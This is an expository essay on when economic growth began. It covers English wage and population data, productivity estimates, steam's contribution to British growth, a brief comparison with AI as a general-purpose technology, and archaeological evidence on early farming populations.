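Any break in the output series could come from how historians reconstructed it. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) used wages and population instead, which they consider among the best-measured economic series for the period. They wanted to date when total factor productivity (TFP) began to grow. TFP growth is the part of output growth that extra labour, capital and land do not explain.

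Their simplest model, like Ashraf and Galor's, has a fixed amount of land, so employers will take on more workers only at a lower wage. The labour demand equation is

W_t = (1 − α) A_t (Z / L_t)^α,

where W is the real wage, A productivity, Z land and L labour. In logarithms, written in lower case, it becomes

w_t = φ + a_t − αl_t,

with φ a constant. A 1% rise in the number of workers lowers the wage by about α per cent. Plotted as wages against population, the equation is a downward-sloping line, and a rise in productivity moves the whole line up.

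Fitting a line through all the data on wages and population would give a misleading slope. In a Malthusian economy, higher productivity makes the population grow, so wages and population can rise together even though more workers would by themselves lower wages. To measure the slope, Bouscasse and colleagues used the Black Death of 1348, which changed the population for reasons unrelated to productivity. They divided the change in log wages between the 1340s and the 1360s by the change in log population, which gave a slope of 0.70. They skipped the 1350s because a statute of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level.

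With this slope, a country that lost a third of its people would see wages rise by about 33% if productivity stayed the same. Productivity in any decade is then a_t = w_t + 0.70l_t, plus a constant. If population grows by 10% and wages do not fall, productivity must have risen by at least about 7%.

Before the seventeenth century, real wages in England seem to have had a fixed relationship with population, rising when it fell and falling when it rose. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population and real wages rose steeply. Population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Had productivity grown, the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630 population and wages rose together, which means that productivity had begun to grow.

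To date the change, Bouscasse and colleagues allowed two breaks in productivity growth. They fixed one at 1810, for the industrial revolution, and estimated which decade between 1550 and 1800 contained the other. The most likely was the decade beginning in 1600, and this was also true in more elaborate versions of their model. The evidence for that exact date is moderate, since the simple model gives a 59% probability that the break came before 1640 and a 73% probability that it came before 1680. Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi found that the share of workers in farming began a long fall at about the same time.

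In their preferred model, productivity growth was zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 (95% range 1% to 4%), and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860 (95% range 3% to 8%). Productivity would double in about 350 years at 2% a decade and in about 140 years at 5%.

The method assumes that employers paid workers what an extra worker added to output, which is a strong assumption for an age of serfdom and legal limits on wages. Underpayment by a constant proportion would not affect the estimated growth, but if employers' power to hold wages down faded over time, the method would count the resulting rise in wages as productivity growth. Bouscasse and colleagues argue that any such change was slow and the error therefore small.

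The estimates also help explain why English wages stayed high for so long after the plague. In the preferred model, a doubling of real income raised population growth by only about 3 percentage points a decade. A population hit by plague would have taken 356 years to recover half its loss, or 115 years in a version that allows for changes in the number of days people worked. With such a weak response, wages in a Malthusian economy can stay well above their long-run level for centuries. The preferred model's estimated range for the response includes zero, so there may have been no response at all.

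### How the break at 1810 shrank

The size of the second break depends on how the model treats land. In the simplest version, productivity growth jumps from 4% a decade to 19% after 1810. Adding capital lowers the figures to 3% and 16%, because machines and buildings account for part of the growth. When Bouscasse and colleagues also let the importance of land change after 1760, the estimate for growth after 1810 drops to 5%.

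Bouscasse and colleagues inferred the importance of land from rents. Labour and capital grew very quickly after 1760, and if production had still needed land as much as before, landowners could have charged far more for it, but rents rose only modestly. The model therefore implies that a 1% increase in land would have raised output by 0.54% before industrialisation and by 0.29% by 1860. They attribute the fall mainly to coal-fired steam power, which replaced energy from woodland and from crops fed to animals and people.

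England's population more than tripled between 1740 and 1860. With the old slope of 0.70, a tripling would by itself cut wages by 54%. Wages rose instead, so a model with this slope requires a huge increase in productivity to explain the rise. By 1860 the estimated slope was only about 0.45, at which a tripling cuts wages by 39%, so explaining the rise would require less productivity growth.

This doesn't make the change in the economy any smaller. Escaping the limits of land was one of the most important developments of the industrial revolution, and Bouscasse and colleagues accept that it can be called either productivity growth or structural change, depending on how detailed the model is. They calculate that, in the version with changing days of work, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages fourfold if land had its pre-industrial importance, but eighteenfold if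 it had the importance it had in 1860.

Successive versions of the study show how much the treatment of land matters.

| Version | Growth per decade before the second break | Growth per decade after it | Rise in productivity, 1500–1850 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 4% (1600–1810) | 18% | About 440% | No capital; importance of land constant |
| 2023 | 3% (1600–1760) | 6% (1770–1860) | About 130% | Capital included; importance of land falls; days worked vary |
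| 2025 | 2% (1600–1800) | 5% (1810–1860) | 95% | As in 2023, but days worked constant and slope taken from the Black Death |

The paper's interpretation changed along with its figures. In the first of these versions of *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) wrote that their results supported "the notion that the Industrial Revolution was revolutionary", and placed themselves closer to Deane and Cole than to Crafts and Harley. In the 2023 version, they attributed much of the faster output growth to the declining importance of land.

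The smaller difference between the 2023 and 2025 versions comes largely from their assumptions about days worked. When the 2025 article allows days worked to vary, using Humphries and Weisdorf's estimates, productivity growth is again 3% and then 6% a decade. The first break stayed at 1600 in all three versions, so its date is much firmer than the size of the second break.

### Clark's productivity series

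Before this study, the fullest productivity series for England was Clark's, which begins in 1209. Clark calculated it from incomes, as he did his GDP estimates. Economists call this the dual approach to measuring productivity. If the real wage, the rent of an acre and the return on capital rise on average, the same inputs must be producing more. To calculate that average, Clark weighted the change in each payment by its share of national income.

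Clark's series implies that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. This is hard to believe, because the economic historian Robert Allen, working from outputs and inputs, found that productivity in farming alone was 162% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Clark himself wrote that the swings in his series implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the pre-industrial economy, unless they were measurement errors.

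Bouscasse and colleagues explained why Clark's results differ from theirs. A mistake in Clark's 2010 series, which he corrected in 2016, made productivity appear to drop by about 22% between the 1540s and the 1550s. The evidence on medieval rents is also weak. Between 1250 and 1500, rents fell by 32% in his 2010 series but rose by 45% in his 2016 series. He also had to guess how much labour and capital the economy used, and assumed that a constant 34% of the population worked 300 days a year.

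When Bouscasse and colleagues put their own wages, rents, returns and shares into Clark's type of formula, the results closely matched their preferred series. Their disagreement with Clark therefore comes mostly from the data and the weights. Before 1760, their model does not use Clark's weakest data. They still depend on him for wages, and partly for population before 1540, but they got similar results with other wage series and with Broadberry and colleagues' population figures.

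### Engels' pause

For decades, workers gained little from rising productivity. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) named this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the workers' condition in 1845. Allen calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

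Allen's explanation is a shortage of capital. New technology required machinery, and growing towns needed housing and other infrastructure. Employers could not easily use extra labour in place of capital, so the return on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to more than 20% in the mid-nineteenth. Profits rose from a fifth of national income to over two-fifths. Most saving came out of profits and rents, so higher profits paid for more investment. By mid-century there was enough capital for the new technology, and wages began to rise in line with output.

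Allen set his model's parameters to match the shares of wages, profits and rent in 1770 and 1860, so its fit in those years is not a test of the model. But it also reproduces the timing of the changes in between. Other historians have blamed the pause in wage growth on bad harvests and the Napoleonic Wars, or on the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen suggests that these were incidental, since his model produces the pause without them. That is a weak reason to dismiss them, because a model can fit the record while leaving out a real cause.

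*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2020) disputes that profits grew at the expense of wages. Crafts recalculated the rise in output per worker by Allen's method and got 39% instead of 46%, and the newer national accounts give nearly the same figure. He also points out that wages rose 18% when adjusted by Allen's own cost-of-living index.

How one adjusts wages for prices matters more. Economists divide money wages by the cost of living to measure what workers could buy, but they should divide by the prices of everything the country produced to measure workers' share of output. Britain made large amounts of cotton cloth for export, and its price was falling quickly. By 1850, wages adjusted for the prices of British output were 65% above their 1780 level, while output per worker was up 54%. Workers' purchasing power had grown more slowly than wages measured this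 way.

On this basis Crafts estimates that labour's share of national income rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. The share going to profits also rose, while landowners' share fell. In Allen's figures, labour's share falls from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth. Crafts's measure suits this question better, but Allen lacked the price data to use it. Crafts's estimates weaken the claim that capitalists took most of the gains, although he agrees that living standards rose slowly.

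Bouscasse and colleagues use Clark's wage series, in which real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800 while productivity rose. Their model attributes this to population growth, which put more workers on the same land. In the series that Allen and Charles Feinstein compiled, the pause in wage growth continues into the nineteenth century, so the rival explanations partly concern different decades.

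Crafts has also estimated how much population growth pushed down on wages. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13% a year, while the pre-industrial economy could have supported growth of slightly less than 0.5% without wages falling. By 1820 there were about 35% more people than that limit would have allowed. He estimates that in earlier centuries this would have cut wages by about a quarter (compounding the elasticity he uses gives about a fifth). Instead, wages rose by nearly 12% over the period, a small increase but a considerable achievement given the fall that would once have been expected.

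Allen's simulations support part of this explanation. When he ran his model without population growth, the pause disappeared. But he noted that population grew just as quickly after 1860, when wages kept up with output, so population growth alone cannot explain the pause. Something else must have changed by then. Allen argues that it was the supply of capital, while Bouscasse and colleagues argue that it was the economy's dependence on land. Population growth has the strongest support of the proposed causes, because economists who disagree about profits all give it a large role.

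Because of the pause, wages alone are a poor guide for dating the industrial revolution. An observer in 1800 who looked only at what a labourer could buy would have missed two centuries of productivity growth.

### Two accelerations

The output series and the wage record both show almost no trend growth before the seventeenth century. In both, the Black Death made the survivors better off but did not start lasting growth. Sustained growth began well before the factories, in about 1600 according to Bouscasse and colleagues and in 1663 according to Crafts and Mills. Output per person grew much faster between 1663 and 1707 than in the century after, but Bouscasse and colleagues' simple model shows no such spurt in productivity, which grew by 4.2% a decade in 1640–1680 and 4.5% in 1680–1810.

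Both studies also find that growth rose again early in the nineteenth century. Bouscasse and colleagues date this rise to 1810, which they fixed in advance, and Crafts and Mills date it to 1822, which they picked from a graph. The dates are close, but neither came from a formal search. The size of the second acceleration also depends on the measure. Growth in output per person became almost four times as fast. Productivity growth became about two and a half times as fast if the importance of land fell, and about five times as fast if it stayed the same.

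## How much of the growth came from steam

Steam power added almost nothing to British productivity growth before 1830, although it is the invention most closely associated with the industrial revolution. Its largest contribution came between 1850 and 1870, about a century after Watt's patent. Economic historians reached these results with two related methods, growth accounting and social savings.

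### Growth accounting

Growth accounting divides the growth of output among its sources. For Britain, Crafts used the formula

ΔY/Y = α ΔK/K + (1 − α) ΔL/L + ΔA/A.

The first three fractions are the growth rates of output, capital and hours worked. The weight α is the share of national income that goes to profits, assuming that under competition each input earns what it adds to output. The last term, TFP growth, is the remaining growth in output.

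Between 1800 and 1830, output grew by 1.62% a year, capital by 1.59% and hours worked by 1.33%, and Crafts set α at 0.4. TFP growth was therefore

1.62 − 0.4 × 1.59 − 0.6 × 1.33 = 0.19% a year.

In 1981 Feinstein estimated TFP growth at 1.3%. The later estimate is lower almost entirely because it uses a lower figure for output growth. With Feinstein's weights and input figures, output growth of 1.62% would leave only 0.22% for TFP.

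A remainder this small is sensitive to the choice of inputs and to errors in the data. Crafts and Woltjer (2021), in *Growth accounting in economic history*, treated land as a third input and got a remainder of 0.37% for the same years, because land hardly grew. Even a modest error in output growth could be larger than either figure.

Prices provide a separate check on productivity growth. In *Factor Prices and Productivity Growth During the British Industrial Revolution*, Antràs and Voth (2003) applied the dual approach, which Clark also used, to wages, rents and the cost of capital. They had to use government bond yields in place of private interest rates. Their preferred estimate of TFP growth is 0.27% a year for 1770–1800 and 0.54% for 1800–1830, which is higher than Crafts's but less than half of Feinstein's. Both this method and the national accounts show slow productivity growth before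 1830, but after 1830 growth slowed to 0.33% in Antràs and Voth's estimates and sped up in the national accounts.

### Social savings

The social saving of an invention is the extra cost of doing the same work without it. Robert Fogel made the method famous in 1964 with a study of American railways. If canals charge p_W to move a ton of goods, railways charge p_R, and railways carry q_R tons, the social saving is

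(p_W − p_R) × q_R.

This normally overstates the loss, since people would have sent fewer goods at the higher price.

Crafts (2002), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, cites two estimates of steam's contribution to the British economy. G. N. von Tunzelmann calculated that without Watt's engine, national income in 1800 would have been about 0.1% lower. That is roughly a month's growth, since the economy was then growing by about 1.2% a year. G. R. Hawke put the social saving of railways in England and Wales in 1850 at £9.7 million, or 1.9% of Britain's £523 million GDP. That equals about nine months' growth at the rate of the time.

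When input prices are constant, a fall in the cost of a service equals the growth of TFP in providing it, so a social saving can be converted into a contribution to growth. A horsepower of steam cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, both in 1900 prices. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, Crafts (2004) multiplied the difference by the 9.66 million horsepower in use to get a saving of £37.7 million, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over forty years, this is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year.

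### Steam's contribution, period by period

Crafts added the effect of capital deepening (an increase in capital per worker) to the savings from cheaper steam. He calculated this effect by multiplying the growth of steam capital per worker by the share of national income that this capital earned. The table shows the two effects together, in percentage points of yearly growth in labour productivity.

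| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | Negligible | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Different early figures from Crafts's 2002 draft are also in circulation. The draft put steam's contribution at less than 0.01 points a year throughout 1760–1830 and at 0.24 points in 1830–1860. The published figure for 1800–1830 is higher mainly because Crafts doubled his estimate of steam engines' share of income, from 0.2% to 0.4%. For 1830–1860, the published figures imply an average of about 0.27 points a year.

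In 2019 Crafts wrote that steam added 0.003 points to labour productivity growth and 0.014 points to TFP growth between 1760 and 1830. He appears to have switched the two numbers. Crafts and Woltjer give 0.003 as the TFP part and 0.014 as the total, which agrees with the 2004 article.

In every version, steam contributed little to growth before 1830. Labour productivity grew by 0.29% a year between 1800 and 1830, and steam accounted for 0.02 percentage points of that. Growth then rose to 1.11% a year in 1830–1856 and 2.06% in 1856–1873. Steam accounted for roughly a fifth of growth in each of these two periods, and for less than half even at its peak.

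### Cheap water, thirsty engines and small industries

Steam horsepower per worker grew by about 4% to 5% a year in each of the periods in the table. But in 1800–1830 steam engines earned only 0.4% of national income, so 3.9% growth in horsepower added less than 0.02 percentage points to annual growth (3.9% × 0.4%). By 1870–1910 their share was 2.2%, so the same growth rate contributed more than five times as much.

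Steam's share stayed small for so long because water power was a good alternative. In 1800 British water wheels supplied 120,000 horsepower and steam engines 35,000. Steam did not catch up until 1830, when each supplied about 165,000. By 1870 steam supplied about 2 million horsepower, but mines and cotton mills used almost half of it, and farms and most services used hardly any.

The engines were also expensive to run. According to Crafts, the Newcomen engines in use before Watt burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower each hour. Watt's engine cut this to 12.5 pounds, and high-pressure engines cut it to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century. In a typical Manchester textile mill, a horsepower cost £20.4 a year in both 1800 and 1830. It fell to £13.4 in 1850 and £8.0 in 1870.

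Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was very expensive, were already using high-pressure steam early in the century. Their improvements saved coal worth £84,300 a year by the early 1830s, a trivial sum relative to the whole economy. Lancashire mill owners had cheap coal and needed reliable power, so the Cornish design did not pay for them. High-pressure steam became cost-effective in textile mills only after the invention of the Lancashire boiler in the early 1840s.

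At sea the delay was longer still. Early steamships had to carry so much coal that they had little room for cargo, and in 1870 the longest profitable voyage was still about 3,500 miles. Railways had an effect much sooner. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, and railways added 0.16 points a year to growth over the next two decades. The length of steam's delay therefore depends partly on the starting point, since it was about 80 years from Watt's engine but at most 20 from the first major railway.

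Inventions other than steam also added little to total growth, because the industries that used them were small. Crafts and Woltjer report that a group of modernised industries, including cotton and iron, made up 29% of the economy between 1780 and 1860. Total factor productivity (TFP) in this group grew by 1.2% a year, against 0.3% elsewhere. The group accounted for almost two-thirds of TFP growth, but growth across the whole economy was still only about 0.5% a year.

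### Electricity and computers

Economists call steam a general-purpose technology, one that improves over time, spreads to many uses and prompts further inventions. Electricity and information and communications technology (ICT) are the other standard examples. Crafts and Woltjer compared how much each of the three added to yearly growth in labour productivity, again in percentage points.

| Technology and country | Period | Contribution |
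|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1830 | 0.014 |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–1870 | 0.30 |
| Steam, Britain | 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | 0.10 |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–1929 | 0.14, or 0.37 with spillovers |
| Electricity, United States | 1929–1941 | 0.20 |
| ICT, United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 |
| ICT, United States | 1995–2004 | 1.50 |
| ICT, United States | 2004–2012 | 0.64 |

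Spillovers are gains that a technology brings to its users beyond the return on the capital invested in it. For example, American manufacturers who replaced a central steam engine with a separate electric motor on each machine could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the work more efficiently.

These figures replace a much higher estimate for electricity. In his 2002 draft, Crafts put electricity's contribution at 0.54 points a year for 1899–1929 and concluded that it contributed far more than steam. In the newer figures, electricity's contribution in its best decade, including spillovers, is about the same as steam's in 1850–1870, excluding spillovers.

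The revision also affects the usual account of electricity's delay, in which the main gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after Thomas Edison began distributing power in New York in 1882. Electricity's contribution peaked in the 1920s only if the estimated spillovers are included; without them, it was larger in the 1930s.

ICT's lead is more secure, though part of it comes from how statisticians measure prices. American price indices for computers allow for improvements in quality, while no such index exists for steam engines. Crafts estimated that this adjustment added a little under 0.2 points a year to ICT's contribution. Subtracting that from his earlier figure of 0.68 for 1974–1990 leaves about 0.5, still more than steam contributed in any period.

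By 1987, the effect of computers on productivity was already remarkably large compared with that of steam and electricity. Yet that year the economist Robert Solow said that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

### What the accounts may miss

Crafts's figures for steam leave out spillovers because economists have no agreed way to measure them. These spillovers were probably small before 1850. Von Tunzelmann pointed out that inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other kinds of power. Hawke found that railways did little to change where industry was located, since canals had already made large manufacturing towns possible.

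The omission is more serious after 1850. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, supplied power more smoothly and made larger factories practical, and steamships allowed countries to specialise more. Including these effects would make steam's contribution larger but even more concentrated in the late nineteenth century. The effects could be substantial, since including spillovers more than doubles the estimate for electricity in the 1920s.

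Fogel would have counted only the TFP part of the contribution, because railway investors could have earned a normal return on something else. By that standard, steam added 0.04 percentage points a year in 1830–1850 instead of 0.20, and 0.21 in 1850–1870 instead of 0.41. The true contribution probably lies between the two estimates, because Britain probably could not have found other projects on the scale of the railways without accepting lower returns.

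Another criticism is that TFP understates the contribution of technology in general. A spinning machine is both an invention and a piece of capital, and ordinary growth accounting attributes part of its effect to investment. In the 2002 draft, Crafts added capital deepening in the modernised industries to TFP growth. With the output figures then current, labour productivity grew by 0.78% a year between 1780 and 1860, and the adjustment raised technology's contribution from 0.56 to 0.68 percentage points, or 87% of the total. Crafts (2004), the published version of *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, concluded that technological change accounted for the whole acceleration in labour productivity. The adjustment does not raise the estimates for steam, which already include capital, but it shows that invention can have contributed a lot to growth even if steam contributed little.

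Peter Temin questioned whether progress was confined to a few industries. Britain exported a wide range of manufactured goods, and he argued that it would have had to import most of them if only cotton, iron and a few other industries had become more productive. Crafts and Harley answered with a model of the economy in which slow, concentrated progress was consistent with the trade figures. Antràs and Voth note, however, that the model had some puzzling implications.

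Price indices can miss much of the value of new goods. Correcting for this could easily raise the estimate of TFP growth without restoring Feinstein's 1.3%. Any output growth missing from the accounts is also missing from TFP growth, point for point. If the accounts understated output growth by 0.2 points a year, true TFP growth in 1800–1830 would be 0.39%, twice the current estimate. To reach 1.3%, the accounts would have to miss 1.1 points every year, and output in 1830 would have to be almost 40% higher than they show.

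### Artificial intelligence as the next case

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, used this history to argue that AI could have a large effect on productivity, but only after a delay, which he expected to be shorter than for steam or electricity. In the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), his reasons for expecting this are better science, more spending on research, more developed capital markets and the ability of machine-learning systems to improve themselves. These are plausible, but the historical trend towards shorter delays rests on three technologies, and the length of each delay depends on which invention and which effect one dates.

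Crafts also argued that the essence of the industrial revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run but did not raise productivity in the short run. AI might do the same by making research more productive. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish innovations that raise growth only until everyone has adopted them from two kinds with lasting effects, general-purpose technologies and inventions in the method of invention. They consider AI's effect on labour productivity still uncertain.

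Crafts's method for steam would capture only part of such an effect. It counts the capital that embodies a technology and the falling cost of producing that technology. If AI helped chemists discover a better battery, the gain would appear as TFP growth in battery manufacturing, and a growth accountant would credit it to AI only after estimating spillovers separately.

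## Archaeological evidence on the spread of farming

Growth accounting needs figures for output, labour and capital, but nobody recorded any for the first farmers, so archaeologists have to measure the agricultural revolution from charcoal, bones, seeds and house floors. V. Gordon Childe, who popularised the term "Neolithic Revolution" in the 1930s, took the industrial revolution as his model. Britain's population curve had bent sharply upward during that period, and he expected earlier revolutions to have left a similar bend. Many later archaeologists instead describe the move to farming as taking thousands of years.

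### Counting people with radiocarbon dates

Plants and animals take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that decays at a known rate after they die. The amount left in charcoal or bone shows roughly how old it is. In 1987 John Rick proposed using the number of radiocarbon dates as a stand-in for population, because more people leave more hearths, food remains and graves.

Researchers first gather the dates from a region and calibrate them. The level of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied, so they have to match each radiocarbon age against a curve built from samples of known age. Each sample then has a range of possible calendar years, some likelier than others. Averaging over all the samples gives

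f(t) = [f₁(t) + f₂(t) + … + fₙ(t)] / n,

where f₁(t) is the probability that the first sample dates from year t, and n is the number of samples. Archaeologists call this curve a summed probability distribution. As with output, the slope of its logarithm gives the growth rate. The curve shows only relative size, never a head count.

Older remains have had longer to rot or wash away, which makes any population appear to grow. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, corrected for this in a study of 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. They divided their curve by

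N(t) = 5,726,442 / (t + 2,176.4)^1.39,

where t is the age in years and N(t) describes how much material survives from that age. The formula implies that remains from 6,000 years ago are about 2.4 times as likely to survive as remains from 13,000 years ago. Between those dates, the population grew by 0.053% a year without the correction and 0.041% with it. The difference looks small, but over 7,000 years it separates a 41-fold increase from an 18-fold one.

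Uneven sampling is harder to correct. Archaeologists who want to know when farming reached a place may date its oldest farming layers first, and the resulting cluster of dates then looks like a sudden rise in population. A well-funded project can also produce so many dates from one site that they far outnumber those from neighbouring sites. Many researchers therefore treat all dates from one site that fall within, say, 200 radiocarbon years of each other as a single date. Heaton, Al-assam and Bard (2025), in *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation*, argue that this creates its own peaks and troughs, because equal spans of radiocarbon years cover unequal spans of calendar years.

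Their main objection is to the summing itself. On flat stretches of the calibration curve, samples from different centuries have the same radiocarbon age. Heaton and colleagues show that even a single sample can produce a curve with several peaks, which a careless reader would take for several periods of settlement. In another test, they simulated 50 samples from a single 50-year period that ended 2,050 years ago. The summed curve spread over about 150 years and had extra peaks around 2,300 and 1,950 years ago, when there had been no activity. The usual method for estimating its margin of error, which resamples dates from the curve, gave a range that excluded the true answer.

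They advise archaeologists to stop using summed curves. Their alternative estimates how often dated events occurred and allows that rate to jump at a number of dates, which it also estimates from the data. This is in effect a search for structural breaks. However, they demonstrated it on the mammoths, bison and elk of Alaska and Yukon rather than on early farmers.

### Boom and bust in Europe

Stephen Shennan and his colleagues asked in 2013 whether European populations grew steadily after farming arrived. They fitted a curve of constant growth to 13,658 radiocarbon dates from western Europe. They drew 50,000 sets of simulated dates from that curve for each of 12 regions, and calibrated and summed them in the same way as the real ones. Fluctuations caused by calibration or chance should appear in the simulations too. In ten regions the real curve rose above the simulated range around the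 arrival of farming and later fell back, and in Scotland and Ireland it fell well below trend. Some declines were about as large as the 30% to 60% that historians estimate for the Black Death.

The fluctuations did not match changes in the climate. Shennan and his colleagues suggested that farmers had exhausted the soil or outgrown their food supply, but called this speculative.

The reasoning of Heaton and colleagues implies that a test of this kind can show that growth was not constant over the whole period, but not when it departed from the trend. The evidence against steady growth is therefore sound, but the date and depth of each bust need other support, some of which comes from settlement counts. According to *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe*, settlements in most regions grew in number and size for several generations after the first farmers came, then declined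 within a few hundred years. A local bust could also occur because people moved away, without any fall in the total population.

The pattern extends to southern Europe. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* uses 5,263 dates from the central Mediterranean and smooths them with a different method. Growth there began about 8,100 years ago, peaked around 7,500 years ago, and was followed by a decline of about a thousand years.

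### Foragers who grew as fast as farmers

Zahid and colleagues studied foragers in Wyoming and Colorado. The foragers' population grew by 0.041% a year over the long run, a rate that doubles a population in about 1,700 years. This was close to the rate they took from Shennan's European data. They concluded that farming had not raised long-run population growth, and that something common to all humans, such as the global climate or human biology, had held it near 0.04%. The finding is also relevant to whether world population has followed one accelerating curve since prehistory.

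The European rate is weak support for this conclusion. Shennan and his colleagues fitted a single growth rate to the whole period from 10,000 to 4,000 years ago, which includes both foragers and farmers, so it cannot show whether growth changed with farming. They also counted each phase of occupation at a site once, however many people lived there. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) used excavations and descriptions of recent societies to estimate that farmers' settlements held two to eight times as many people as foragers' settlements. A fourfold rise in the number of people per site would not appear in the European curve. Spread over 6,000 years, it would add 0.023 percentage points to yearly growth, more than half of the 0.04% that Zahid and colleagues reported.

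The American foragers may also be unusual, since they were spreading through a continent that people had settled fairly recently. But Zahid and colleagues cite a similar rate for Australia, where people had lived for tens of thousands of years.

Downey and colleagues fitted separate curves to forager and farmer sites in Europe. The table compares the growth rates implied by these curves with other rates.

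| Population | Years ago | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers, Wyoming and Colorado | 13,000–6,000 | 0.041% | 1,700 years |
| World, from estimates that do not use radiocarbon | 12,000–2,000 | 0.043% | 1,600 years |
| Forager sites in Europe, before farming reached each region | 8,000–4,000 | 0.012% | 5,600 years |
| Farming sites in Europe | 8,000–4,000 | 0.092% | 750 years |

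The number of farming sites grew more than seven times as fast as the number of forager sites had, but this exaggerates the effect of farming. Each region had no farming sites until farmers arrived, so their number was bound to rise quickly. The number of forager sites fell over the same years, which offset part of the increase.

The world figure is also a weak check. Zahid and colleagues calculated it from estimates whose compilers put the error at 100%, and it is again a single rate for a period that includes the change to farming.

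Growth also looks faster over shorter periods. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* gives growth rates for European regions that are mostly below 0.5% a year, but some of these are still many times the long-run average. Zahid and colleagues found similar swings among the foragers they studied, with growth or decline over a century more than ten times as fast as the trend. The population was often 25% above or below its trend, and occasionally 50%. At the trend rate, a 50% rise would take a thousand years. Because foragers had booms too, a boom at the arrival of farming is less remarkable than it seems. The farming booms differ in that they occurred in region after region at about the time farmers arrived.

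### Young skeletons and the birth rate

Cemeteries provide a separate measure. Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel, who inferred the increase of two births per woman, divided the number of skeletons aged 5 to 19 by the number of all skeletons aged 5 or over. He left out younger children because their remains are often missing. *A new method for estimating growth and fertility rates using age-at-death ratios* explains why a high share of young skeletons is mainly a sign of more births rather than more child deaths. In a growing population, each generation is larger than the one before, so there are more young people relative to old ones, and a larger share of the dead are young.

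Farming reached different places at different times, so Bocquet-Appel counted years from its local arrival instead of using calendar dates. On calendar dates, a rise in births that spread across Europe region by region would look gradual.

Downey and colleagues repeated the analysis with more sites. They collected data on 212 cemeteries and kept the 101 with good dates, enough skeletons and no sign of mass violence. The median share of young skeletons was 16% among foragers and 27% among farmers, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.006). There was no sign of growth before farming. After farming began, the share rose for about 720 years and then stayed level for nearly a thousand. A later dip resembled the bust in the radiocarbon curves but was too small to distinguish from chance.

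Small cemeteries make the measure noisy. If the true share is 20%, a cemetery of ten people can easily contain no young skeletons or as many as four. People also used some cemeteries for generations, which makes the dates less precise, and estimates of age at death are imperfect. Downey and colleagues reported a significant correlation between the cemetery and radiocarbon curves, and argued that this confirms radiocarbon dates as a measure of population. The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because they smoothed both curves heavily and any two smooth curves that rise after the same event will correlate. The higher share of young skeletons among farmers is more convincing, since it does not depend on radiocarbon counts.

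Bocquet-Appel's estimate for the Levant, where southwest Asian farming began, is much higher than his average. According to *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, he estimated that births per woman there rose from 4.5 to 10.

Such increases seem incompatible with long-run growth of 0.04% a year. Using death rates from modern foragers, Zahid and colleagues calculated that 4.11 births per woman would produce that rate. One more child for every 25 women would double it. By the same arithmetic, two more births per woman would raise growth to roughly 1.6% a year if death rates stayed the same. The population would then double every 44 years and grow a thousandfold in under 450 years, which certainly did not happen.

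Deaths must therefore have risen as well. *Demography of the Early Neolithic Population in Central Balkans* describes the two stages of Bocquet-Appel's theory. In the first, a settled life and a starchy diet raised the birth rate, and the population grew by 1% to 2% a year. In the second, new diseases, contaminated water and food, earlier weaning and poorer nutrition raised the death rate, especially among infants, until it matched the birth rate and growth stopped. The theory fits a short boom followed by a long period of slow growth. Zahid and colleagues accept that growth could have risen temporarily, so the two findings conflict only over how long the faster growth lasted.

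The European evidence comes from places where farming arrived from elsewhere, so it cannot show whether population growth caused people to invent farming. As its title suggests, *Population growth as a driver of initial domestication in Eastern North America* argues that it did in one region where people domesticated plants independently.

### How long it took to domesticate cereals

The ears of wild wheat and barley shatter when ripe and drop their grains to the ground, while those of domesticated plants stay whole until people thresh them. Shattering and threshing leave different scars, so specialists can sort charred fragments from an ancient site and calculate the share that came from non-shattering plants. They also measure the grains, which grew larger under cultivation.

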